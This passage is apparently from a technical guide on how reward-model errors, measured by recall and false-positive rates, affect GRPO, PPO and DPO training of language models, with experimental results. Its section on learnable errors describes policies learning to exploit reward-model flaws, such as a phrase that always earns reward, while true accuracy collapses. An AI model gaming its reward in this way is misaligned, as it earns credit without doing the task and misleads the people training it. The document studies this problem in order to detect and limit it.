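This narrowed the accuracy gap between padded and concise answers without significantly lowering the RewardBench 2 score. It also worked for hedging and answer position. It worked less well for sycophancy and for sensitivity to particular models' styles, which no single direction captured well.

### Altered inputs for a team's own samples

A team can apply the same methods to the labelled responses it has already sampled from its policy. The following set is small enough to build with a script, a language model to do the rewrites and some hand-checking.

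| Domain | Alteration | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reword the formatting instruction and change the responses to match | Ranking stays the same |
| Mathematics | Write the final answer in an equivalent form, such as 1/2 for 0.5 | Ranking stays the same |
| Mathematics | Pad the correct response without changing its steps or answer | Correct response still ranks above the incorrect one |
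| Code | Rename variables, remove comments and reformat both programs | Ranking stays the same |
| Instruction following | Remove bold type and headings where no constraint concerns them | Ranking stays the same |
| Instruction following | Change the constraint so that only the other response meets it | Ranking reverses |
| All | Replace a correct result with a wrong one | Score falls |

The last two rows are controls. A reward model whose scores don't depend on the content of a response would pass most of the other tests perfectly, because those tests wouldn't change anything that affects its scores.

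Each alteration must preserve the label or change it in a known way. For code, the team can rerun the tests. For mathematics, the team should carry the old label over and check a sample by hand, because automatic checkers often fail on rewritten answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an audit in which four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers mathematically identical to the reference. A language model asked to pad a solution may also introduce or fix a mistake.

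The interval formula from the JudgeBench example applies with one pair per prompt. If 15 per cent of verdicts change in one direction or the other, about 230 pairs are enough to measure a drop to within 5 points. With several pairs per prompt, the team should resample whole prompts, as described earlier.

To distinguish memorisation from reliance on style, the team should make the same alteration to public benchmark items and to new prompts of similar difficulty, because a drop in accuracy on the public items alone could have either cause. If accuracy falls by 12 points on the public items and 4 on the new ones, the extra 8 points suggest that the reward model had learned something specific to the benchmark. If it falls by 12 points on both, the model depends on the altered feature wherever it occurs. Testing several reward models on the same items also helps, since a drop they all share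 may come from the alteration itself. The absence of a drop doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorised the benchmark, because it may still recognise the correct answer after a rewrite.

For training, the drop on new prompts matters most. The team should compare the change in score with the usual gap between correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt. Padding that moves the score by 0.2 of that gap will seldom change a ranking, but if it moves the score by 1.5 times the gap, the policy can gain more from changing its style than from getting the answer right. Gupta and Joshi cite a GRPO experiment, using a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps, in which rephrasing the trained policy's responses removed 43 per cent of its gain in reward.

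An alteration can also shift the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. The ranking then stays the same, but a fixed threshold accepts a different share of the responses. A team that plans to use a threshold should therefore recompute recall and the false-positive rate on the altered responses.

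## How reward errors affect training, in theory and in controlled experiments

A reward model that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones can still train a policy. How well it does so depends partly on how often it makes each kind of mistake and on whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn. Simple theory covers the random case, and researchers have tested it by adding errors to the rewards of a reliable checker.

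### How random errors weaken the training signal

Suppose the reward $r$ is 1 if the reward model accepts a response and 0 otherwise. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The reward model accepts correct responses with probability $R$, its recall, and incorrect ones with probability $F$, its false-positive rate. If nothing else about a response affects its chance of acceptance, its expected reward is

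$$E[r \mid c] = F + (R - F)\,c$$

If the policy answers the prompt correctly with probability $p$, its average reward is $F + (R-F)\,p$. Subtracting this average, as GRPO does within each group, gives

$$E[r \mid c] - E[r] = (R - F)(c - p) = J\,(c - p)$$

With a perfect checker, the expected signal would be $c - p$. Random errors therefore multiply the expected signal by J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, or equivalently one minus the sum of the two error rates. The table applies this to a policy that gets 30 per cent of its responses right, and its last two columns show the expected signal for correct and incorrect responses.

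| Reward | Recall | False-positive rate | J | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| J above zero | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| J at zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J below zero | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.14 | 0.06 |

When J is above zero, the policy still moves towards correct responses on average. At zero, the updates are noise with no average direction. Below zero, the policy learns to give wrong answers. A reward model like InternLM2-Reward 7B, which usually ranked the incorrect program above the correct one on MBPP-Plus, could teach a policy to write incorrect code.

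Raising the learning rate can't fully make up for a smaller signal, because the sampling noise doesn't shrink with the signal. In the example with J at 0.6, an equally reliable update needs about three times as many responses. The penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't shrink either. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that under a fixed penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which the policy settles. As long as J is positive, the policy still ends up better than it started, but longer training doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

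### Why GRPO's division changes the result

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and random errors change that too. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the signal is then multiplied by

$$\alpha = J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}}, \qquad \mu = F + Jp$$

where $\mu$ is the share of responses that the reward model accepts. This factor is the correlation between acceptance and correctness. Unlike J, it depends on how often the policy is right. The table compares two reward models that both have a J of 0.6. One makes only false negatives (recall 0.6, false-positive rate 0) and the other only false positives (recall 1, false-positive rate 0.4).

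| Share of responses that are correct | Signal left, false negatives only | Signal left, false positives only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 95% | 0.26 | 0.77 |

False positives do more damage on hard prompts, and false negatives do more on easy ones. The formula overstates this contrast somewhat, because it assumes a group large enough to show the true standard deviation. On the hard prompts in the table, the model with only false negatives accepts 3 per cent of responses. It would accept none in 78 per cent of groups of eight, so those groups would provide no training signal. A perfect checker would accept none in 66 per cent of groups.

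A variant of GRPO called Dr.GRPO leaves out the division, so its signal shrinks by exactly J.

### Estimated error rates for three reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues tested a correction for these effects, which requires an estimate of both error rates. To estimate these rates, they held out 20 per cent of the training problems, took the correct answers and introduced mistakes into half of them, changing numbers in the mathematics answers and adding bugs to the programs. They then scored all the answers with the reward model and counted a positive score as acceptance. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so this gives about 747 correct and 747 corrupted answers.

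They tested two reward models on GSM8K: NVIDIA's AceMath-7B-RM and an 8B RLHFlow outcome reward model, which judges whole solutions. For APPS, a set of competitive programming problems, they used RM-Mistral-7B. The table converts the models' error rates into the other measures, with precision calculated for equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses.

| Reward model | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Recall | Precision | J |
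|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.608 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| RLHFlow 8B outcome model | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.676 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.233 | 0.767 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

RM-Mistral-7B has the highest recall of the three and by far the lowest J, because it accepts more than half of the buggy programs.

El Mansouri and colleagues also derive how many labelled answers such an estimate needs. To estimate J within a relative error of $\delta$, with a probability of at least $1-\eta$, it is enough to have

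$$m \geq \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\eta}$$

labelled answers of each kind. At 95 per cent confidence, 747 of each guarantee J to within about 0.108. This is 18 per cent of AceMath's J and 23.5 per cent of the outcome model's. The required number grows with $1/J^2$, so poor reward models need the most labels. Guaranteeing J within 10 per cent takes about 2,500 answers of each kind for AceMath and 15,600 for RM-Mistral-7B.

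The bound is cautious because it holds for any error rates. The usual normal approximation gives an interval of only ±0.045 for the outcome model with the same 747 answers. However, the sample size may not be 747, because the paper's appendix lists the outcome model's rates as 0.2157 and 0.3235, and no whole number of errors out of 747 gives either figure. Samples of 102 could give both, and the interval would then be about ±0.12.

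The corrupted answers are a bigger concern because a policy's own mistakes often look more plausible than a changed number. Its correct solutions may also be written quite differently from the dataset's, so these rates could be higher or lower than the true rates on the responses that the reward model scored during training.

### Training with and without the correction

The correction replaces each reward $r$ with

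$$\hat r = \frac{r - F}{J}$$

The expected value of $\hat r$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, as with a perfect checker. In Dr.GRPO, subtracting $F$ has no effect because subtracting the group mean cancels it. If all prompts share the same pair of error rates, the correction only divides every advantage by $J$. Multiplying the drift penalty by $J$ and raising the step size to match has the same effect. The correction gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty, but it doesn't identify which rewards were wrong.

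El Mansouri and colleagues first trained on GSM8K with correct rewards that they flipped at known rates. The table shows final accuracy under Dr.GRPO, in per cent.

| False-positive and false-negative rates | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
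| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

Accuracy drops when J is lower, as the theory predicts, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the policy. On the harder MATH benchmark, a J of 0.3 reduced accuracy by 27 points for Qwen3-4B but by only 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B.

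They then used the real reward models and their estimated error rates:

| Task | Policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow 8B outcome model | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | RLHFlow 8B outcome model | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| APPS | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 9.0 | 10.5 |
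| APPS | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 8.6 | 8.7 |

The correction helped in all six cases, by between 0.1 and 6.7 points, but each figure comes from a single run. In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues replace that standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. They also ran GRPO with the corrected rewards but without this replacement, which by their own argument should produce the same advantages as no correction at all. Compared with uncorrected GRPO, it finished 3.7 points lower with the outcome model (72.8 against 76.5) and 0.8 points higher with AceMath. These gaps are a rough measure of how much single runs vary, so differences of 2 or 3 points in the table could be chance.

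The Llama-3.2-1B results with injected errors support the same conclusion. With a J of 0.7, the corrected run beat the run with perfect rewards by 5 points. The correction can at best reproduce the perfect rewards, so more accurate rewards can't explain the gain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation, but with one run of each, chance is just as plausible.

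They also trained without PPO's usual clipping. In a shorter test with injected errors, normal PPO clipping alone raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 6 to 7 points, and the correction added another 4 to 8. It would also be useful to test an uncorrected run with the drift penalty multiplied by J, since a team could make that change without new code.

### Why the more precise reward model trained worse

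AceMath had higher precision and a higher J than the outcome model, but it produced the weaker policy in every uncorrected comparison, by 1.7 points with Qwen3-0.6B, 11.5 points with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.1 points with Qwen3-0.6B under ordinary GRPO. Chance could explain the two smaller differences but probably not the 11.5-point one. GRPO's division can't explain the result either, because AceMath's $\alpha$ is higher than the outcome model's whatever share of responses is correct.

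In the runs with injected errors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 53.0 per cent when the errors were random and J was 0.5. The outcome model's estimated J was slightly lower, at 0.46, but training with it reached 64.0 per cent, almost as high as with perfect rewards. Training with AceMath reached 52.5 per cent, which is closer to what random errors would produce. The gap between the two reward models therefore comes mainly from the outcome model doing better than its J suggests. The outcome model's error rates may have been lower on the policy's own responses than on the calibration answers.

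The threshold of zero may also have put AceMath at a disadvantage. Zero has no special meaning for a score learned only from comparisons, and a lower threshold could have accepted many of the correct answers that AceMath rejected. Its rejections may also have been concentrated on particular problems or ways of writing. If AceMath rejects every response to a problem, the policy learns nothing from that problem. To tell these explanations apart, a team would have to label a sample of the policy's responses and compute both error rates for each prompt.

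### Whether precision matters more than recall

J gives the two error rates equal weight, so raising recall by ten points increases J as much as lowering the false-positive rate by ten points. Some researchers argue that false positives are worse because they reward wrong answers, while false negatives only withhold a reward from correct ones.

An experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) seems to support this view. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. In two of the runs, they had a language model predict whether each program would pass its tests instead of executing the tests. The table gives the trained policy's average score on the real tests for 90 validation problems.

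| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests (average of four runs) | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30B judge (one run) | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4B judge (one run) | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The untrained policy scored 0.487. With the 4B judge, the policy's real score peaked early and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges had recall above 90 per cent, but the 4B judge had lower precision.

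Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues as advising that precision come first, but Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish this. They measured each judge on responses from the policy trained with it. Precision depends on the share of responses that are correct, so the 4B judge's precision may be low partly because its policy wrote poor programs. The judges also differed in ways other than precision, and each was used in only one training run.

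Plesner and colleagues also trained with 25 combinations of injected false-positive and false-negative rates, but this test can't settle the question either. For each group of responses, one random draw decided whether all the passes became failures, and another decided whether all the failures became passes. If only one change happened, every response got the same reward and the model learned nothing from the group. If both happened, the ranking was reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of each outcome. With rates of 0.30 and 0.05, for example, the ranking is preserved 66.5 per cent of the time, reversed 1.5 per cent of the time and lost otherwise, whichever rate is which. The best scores for these two settings were therefore almost the same, at 0.900 and 0.905.

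A fair test must hold J constant and change only the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi report one such test, which Rad and colleagues ran on code generation. With J at 0.3, a policy trained with mostly false negatives scored 16.0 and one trained with mostly false positives scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 without errors. The 1.4-point difference between the two kinds of error is small, and it is in the direction expected from GRPO's division when a policy fails most of its problems.

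False positives from real tests can also be fairly harmless. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang that compares MBPP's original tests, which passed some faulty programs, with a stricter set. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps. False negatives did clearer harm in a mathematics experiment by Xu and colleagues, which the survey also describes. Restoring the rewards that a rule-based checker had wrongly withheld raised final accuracy from 51.8 to 54.5 per cent.

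None of this supports a general rule that precision matters more. For random errors, a team should compare reward models by J or, if it uses GRPO, by $\alpha$ at its policy's success rate. On hard prompts, $\alpha$ will usually favour the model with fewer false positives. A high-precision model that rejects most correct answers can still have a low J.

### Random errors and errors the policy can learn to trigger

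Separating random errors from errors that follow a pattern resolves much of the disagreement. Policies can still learn when many rewards are randomly wrong. In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed the test results for whole groups of responses, selecting each group with a fixed probability. Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 at the end of training without errors, 0.884 when they reversed 20 per cent of groups, 0.870 at 30 per cent and 0.806 at 40 per cent. With three to six runs at each level, the interval for the change at 20 per cent extends from a 2.9-point drop to a 1.8-point gain, so a moderate loss remains possible.

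Reward errors did more harm when they affected individual responses rather than whole groups. Reversing the rewards of 10 per cent of individual responses lowered the same model's final score from 0.884 to 0.863, whereas reversing all the rewards in 10 per cent of groups left it at 0.883. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Reversing a whole group doesn't change its standard deviation, so the average training signal shrinks only to 0.8 of its error-free size. Reversing individual rewards shrinks it to about 0.62 if nine-tenths of responses are correct. Reward models score each response separately, so the individual-response results are a better guide for teams using them than the milder whole-group results.

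The effect of reward errors also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv in which reversing the rewards for 40 per cent of questions lowered the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 per cent of questions were reversed, although the reward's J was still 0.4.

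Learnable errors differ because training can make them more common. Suppose a reward model judges every response correctly, except that it accepts any response containing a certain phrase. The policy uses the phrase in 1 per cent of its responses and gets 30 per cent of its answers right. The false-positive rate is 1 per cent and J is 0.99, so the reward model looks almost perfect. But a response with the phrase always earns the reward, while one without it does so only 30 per cent of the time. Training therefore makes the phrase more common. Once 90 per cent of responses contain it, the false-positive rate rises to 90 per cent and J falls to 0.1.

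Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of reward errors in simple arithmetic tasks by making a checker accept wrong answers that had a particular feature. With one such feature, the share of correct answers at the end of training fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the feature at the start of training and how much extra reward the feature brought. When the feature earned a false reward only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

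In a middle case, errors follow a pattern but the policy cannot trigger them. Zhang's leaky tests are probably an example, since certain problems had weak tests whatever the policy wrote. Wrong reference answers can do more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction based on error rates failed here even when it used the true rates, because the errors depended on the question.

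This explains how one paper can call an imperfect verifier good enough while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. It also means that J measured before training predicts the effect of random errors but is barely affected by an error that is rare at first and easy to learn. The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy on labelled responses stalls or falls. A team should therefore measure J again on new responses from the policy as training proceeds.

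### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

A reward model can also fail without making any ranking errors, if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = E_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - E_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

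The second form is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. Pairwise accuracy uses only the order of the scores.

Suppose a policy gives four responses to a prompt with equal probability, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Response | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | −0.3 |
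| 3 | −0.3 | −0.01 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.9 | −0.03 | −0.7 |
| Pairwise accuracy | – | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | – | 0.0005 | 0.35 |

Model A ranks every response correctly, while Model B puts responses 2 and 3 in the wrong order. In a simple policy with a separate parameter for each response, one small update with the raw, mean-centred scores changes each parameter in proportion to how far that response's score is from the average. Model B's update raises average true quality 22 times as much as Model A's.

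Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. Model B's variance is 700 times Model A's, so the minimum time would be about nine times as long under Model A as under Model B, other things being equal. Because this is only a lower limit, high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

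This comparison assumes that both models use the same scale. Multiplying Model A's scores by 30 would remove most of the difference. GRPO rescales the scores in every group, so under GRPO Model A's update would be about 20 per cent better than Model B's in this example. However, an error of 0.03 in a single score could change Model A's ranking.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with an algorithm that subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's judgments and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the six, with all scores on a common scale.

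| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM's ranking with smaller gaps | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models even worked better than ArmoRM, whose reward variance was 0.256. With longer training, the true reward under the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could fall. The gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so the exact values mean little. The experiment also measured agreement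 with ArmoRM, not correctness on tasks with a checkable answer.

Reward variance depends on the policy, so the best reward model can differ between policies. A reward model that gives one excellent answer a high score and every other answer the same low score can quickly improve a policy that sometimes writes that answer, but it gives almost no signal to a policy that hardly ever does. Razin and colleagues tested four published reward models on several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies and similarly found that the reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. High variance alone was not enough. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on RewardBench, had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most in training, but the true reward did not rise to match.

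## Training runs with pretrained reward models

A test score is useful only if it predicts how a reward model will affect the policy trained with it. Few researchers have checked directly whether scores do, because the check requires a separate training run for each reward model. In the published runs, labelled tests identified very weak reward models but often ranked the rest in the wrong order. Good best-of-N results did not guarantee good PPO results either.

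### Nine reward models in one DPO experiment

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label training data for the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models, and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and the training set of MATH. The policy wrote 16 responses to every prompt. The response that a reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and the one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. They used the same draw for every reward model, so the nine datasets differed only in how the reward models ranked the responses.

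They trained one policy on each of the nine datasets with DPO and entered the policies in Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three Llama models that had not had this DPO training. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, and each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons.

| Reward model | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
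| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (untrained policy) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The differences are small. The InternLM2 7B policy led the untrained one by 26 points, which corresponds to winning about 54 per cent of votes. If the errors in two scores are independent, the interval for their difference is about ±13 points. Four reward models therefore produced a clear improvement, but ArmoRM's gain of 11 points could be due to chance. The other four, including both Skywork models, made no measurable difference.

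The correctness tests would have predicted this order poorly. InternLM2 7B ranked programs worse than chance but still produced the third-best policy, while InternLM2 20B had a higher average accuracy and produced no gain. Based on the published figures, the correlation between average accuracy on PPE's correctness test and Arena score is about 0.60 across the nine reward models. The correlation is about 0.75 for MATH alone, 0.41 for MBPP-Plus and 0.16 for IFEval. With only nine models, the 95 per cent interval around 0.60 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9.

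Frick and colleagues also found that mathematics was the most predictive of the five benchmarks. Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human votes was the best predictor overall, which is unsurprising because votes also decided the outcome. Arena visitors mostly judge general conversation, so a reward model can do well in this experiment and still lead a policy to write faulty code.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues had picked popular models with high RewardBench scores, and within such a narrow range other differences can easily outweigh the score. The result is therefore not a reason for a team to prefer reward models with low scores.

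### Why the weakest domain was a better predictor

Frick and colleagues also tested ways to combine a reward model's results across kinds of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and instruction following. They put the human-vote results for each kind on a common scale and tried summarizing each reward model by different points between its worst and best result. For nearly every measure, points nearer the worst result predicted the Arena score better. For accuracy, the correlation reached 0.80 near the worst result.

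Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. This could happen in DPO even without repeated sampling. If a reward model overrates a certain kind of bad program, those programs become the chosen responses in the coding data, however well the model ranks essays. The finding is plausible, but Frick and colleagues compared many ways of combining the results on only nine models, so the 0.80 is probably somewhat inflated. A team can still use the idea by setting a minimum score for each domain instead of relying on an average.

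### What DPO leaves out

In this experiment, the policy wrote all the responses before training began, and the reward model ranked them only once. If the policy later developed a habit that the reward model would overrate, the reward model never scored responses that showed it. In PPO and GRPO, the reward model scores new responses after every update, so training can reinforce such a habit.

This may explain why InternLM2 7B did well here even though its best-of-N accuracy dropped a lot at high N. Frick and colleagues note that measures of that drop may matter little for DPO but matter more for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimisation. They limit their conclusions to this base model and training method.

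### Best-of-N and PPO with RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested both best-of-N and PPO. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example responses. The prompts came from seven benchmarks of mathematics, code, instruction following, knowledge and general chat. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The reward models' average results correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87.

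This figure is high partly because the 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which strengthens any correlation, and partly because Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies answered so many prompts correctly that the choice of response mattered less. The correlation was lower for IFEval than for most other tasks, so the overall score is a less reliable guide to instruction following.

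The same Tulu policy was trained with PPO using each of 17 reward models, and the results were averaged over nine tasks. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1. The table groups the reward models by their base model and training data.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, very low scores | 3 | 6.1, 22.1, 41.4 | 20.8, 39.7, 49.8 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
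| Llama 3.1 Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmark separated the very weak reward models from the others. Among the nine in the first row, however, a higher benchmark score brought no benefit. The policy reached 60.2 with the lowest-scoring one and 59.8 with the highest-scoring one. The reward models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the best benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, so a team using either test would have chosen one of them, but two of the three raised the policy's score by less than two points.

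Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, not the last one. This hides any decline later in training, and picking the highest of several noisy results slightly inflates every reported score. They also trained a policy with DPO on the preference data they used for many of the reward models. It reached 60.3, so in this set-up PPO gained at most 0.4 points over DPO, which is simpler.

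### The effect of the reward model's lineage

A reward model shares a lineage with the policy if both descend from the same fine-tuned model. Malik and colleagues' results offer a fairly clean test of whether shared lineage matters. They trained several reward models on the same Tulu preference data. The policy scored between 59.5 and 60.7 when trained with the reward models built on Tulu, and 56.4 when trained with one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The gap remained when they lowered the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, from 0.05 to 0.0325.

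The size of the gap is surprising because Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, use the same tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens), and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues didn't test reward models with a different tokeniser because doing so would have complicated the implementation, so their results don't cover using a Llama-based reward model to train a Qwen policy.

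The prompts used to train the reward model had a smaller effect. The policy scored 60.4 with a Tulu-based reward model trained on both Skywork and Tulu preferences, and 57.0 and 58.5 with those trained only on Skywork preferences. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, so the Skywork-only reward models had to score answers to kinds of prompt that were not in their training data.

The cause of the lineage effect is unclear. Reward models slightly favour the outputs of their own base model, so one from another lineage may pull the policy towards a style that doesn't suit it. Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their mismatched group contains only three reward models, all trained from the same base model.

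### Copying the recipe instead of the checkpoint

Because of these results, Malik and colleagues advise teams to take the recipe of a top leaderboard model (its preference data and training settings) and apply it to a base model from the policy's own lineage, rather than download the top model and use it directly. In practice, a team would turn its own fine-tuned model into a scalar reward model and train it on the published preference pairs plus pairs from prompts like its own.

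Among the models covered here, a team can do this with Skywork-Reward v0.2 and ArmoRM. With Skywork-Reward-V2 and InternLM2-Reward, it can copy only the methods, because the training data are not public. The Skywork-only runs above also show why public pairs alone may not be enough.

Following the advice makes a published reward model much less convenient, since the team still has to train one. A team that can't train its own should at least prefer a candidate from its policy's lineage, and plan a longer pilot run if the lineages differ.

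### PPO with Skywork-Reward-V2 and InternLM2-Reward

Reward models can still work when they are built on a different model family from the model being trained. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows this in one of the few published comparisons of Skywork-Reward-V2 and InternLM2-Reward in PPO. The study used three of each, none built on Qwen, to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The questions asked for advice on topics such as lifestyle and the arts, and a larger Qwen model judged whether each response covered the points that mattered to the person who asked.

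In the table, test accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model ordered correctly on Ma and colleagues' own benchmark. All figures are averages over three subject areas.

| Reward model | Test accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
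| InternLM2-Reward 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The untrained policy scored 0.136. Best-of-16 improved on that with all six reward models, but PPO with four of them made the policy worse in at least one subject area. The policy trained with the 8B Skywork model scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions and 0.022 on society and culture questions. InternLM2 1.8B was barely better than chance on the test pairs but produced the second-best policy.

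Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark predicts PPO results well, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.37. With six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Their confidence intervals cover the test accuracies but not the variation between training runs.

These results can't be used to rank the reward models for mathematics or code. The policy was tiny, the questions had no checkable answers, and Ma and colleagues set the penalty for diverging from the reference model to zero, which probably made the failures worse. Still, InternLM2 7B clearly beat the 20B version both in these runs and in Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, even though the 7B version has a lower PPE average.

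### Similar test scores, different policies

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with generative reward models. They compared RRM-32B, a published reward model that reasons before giving a verdict, with Qwen3-14B, a general language model used as a judge. The two scored less than a point apart on three benchmarks: 74.7 and 74.1 per cent on HelpSteer3, 88.5 and 87.9 on RewardBench 2 (split into pairs), and 65.1 and 65.2 on PPE's human votes.

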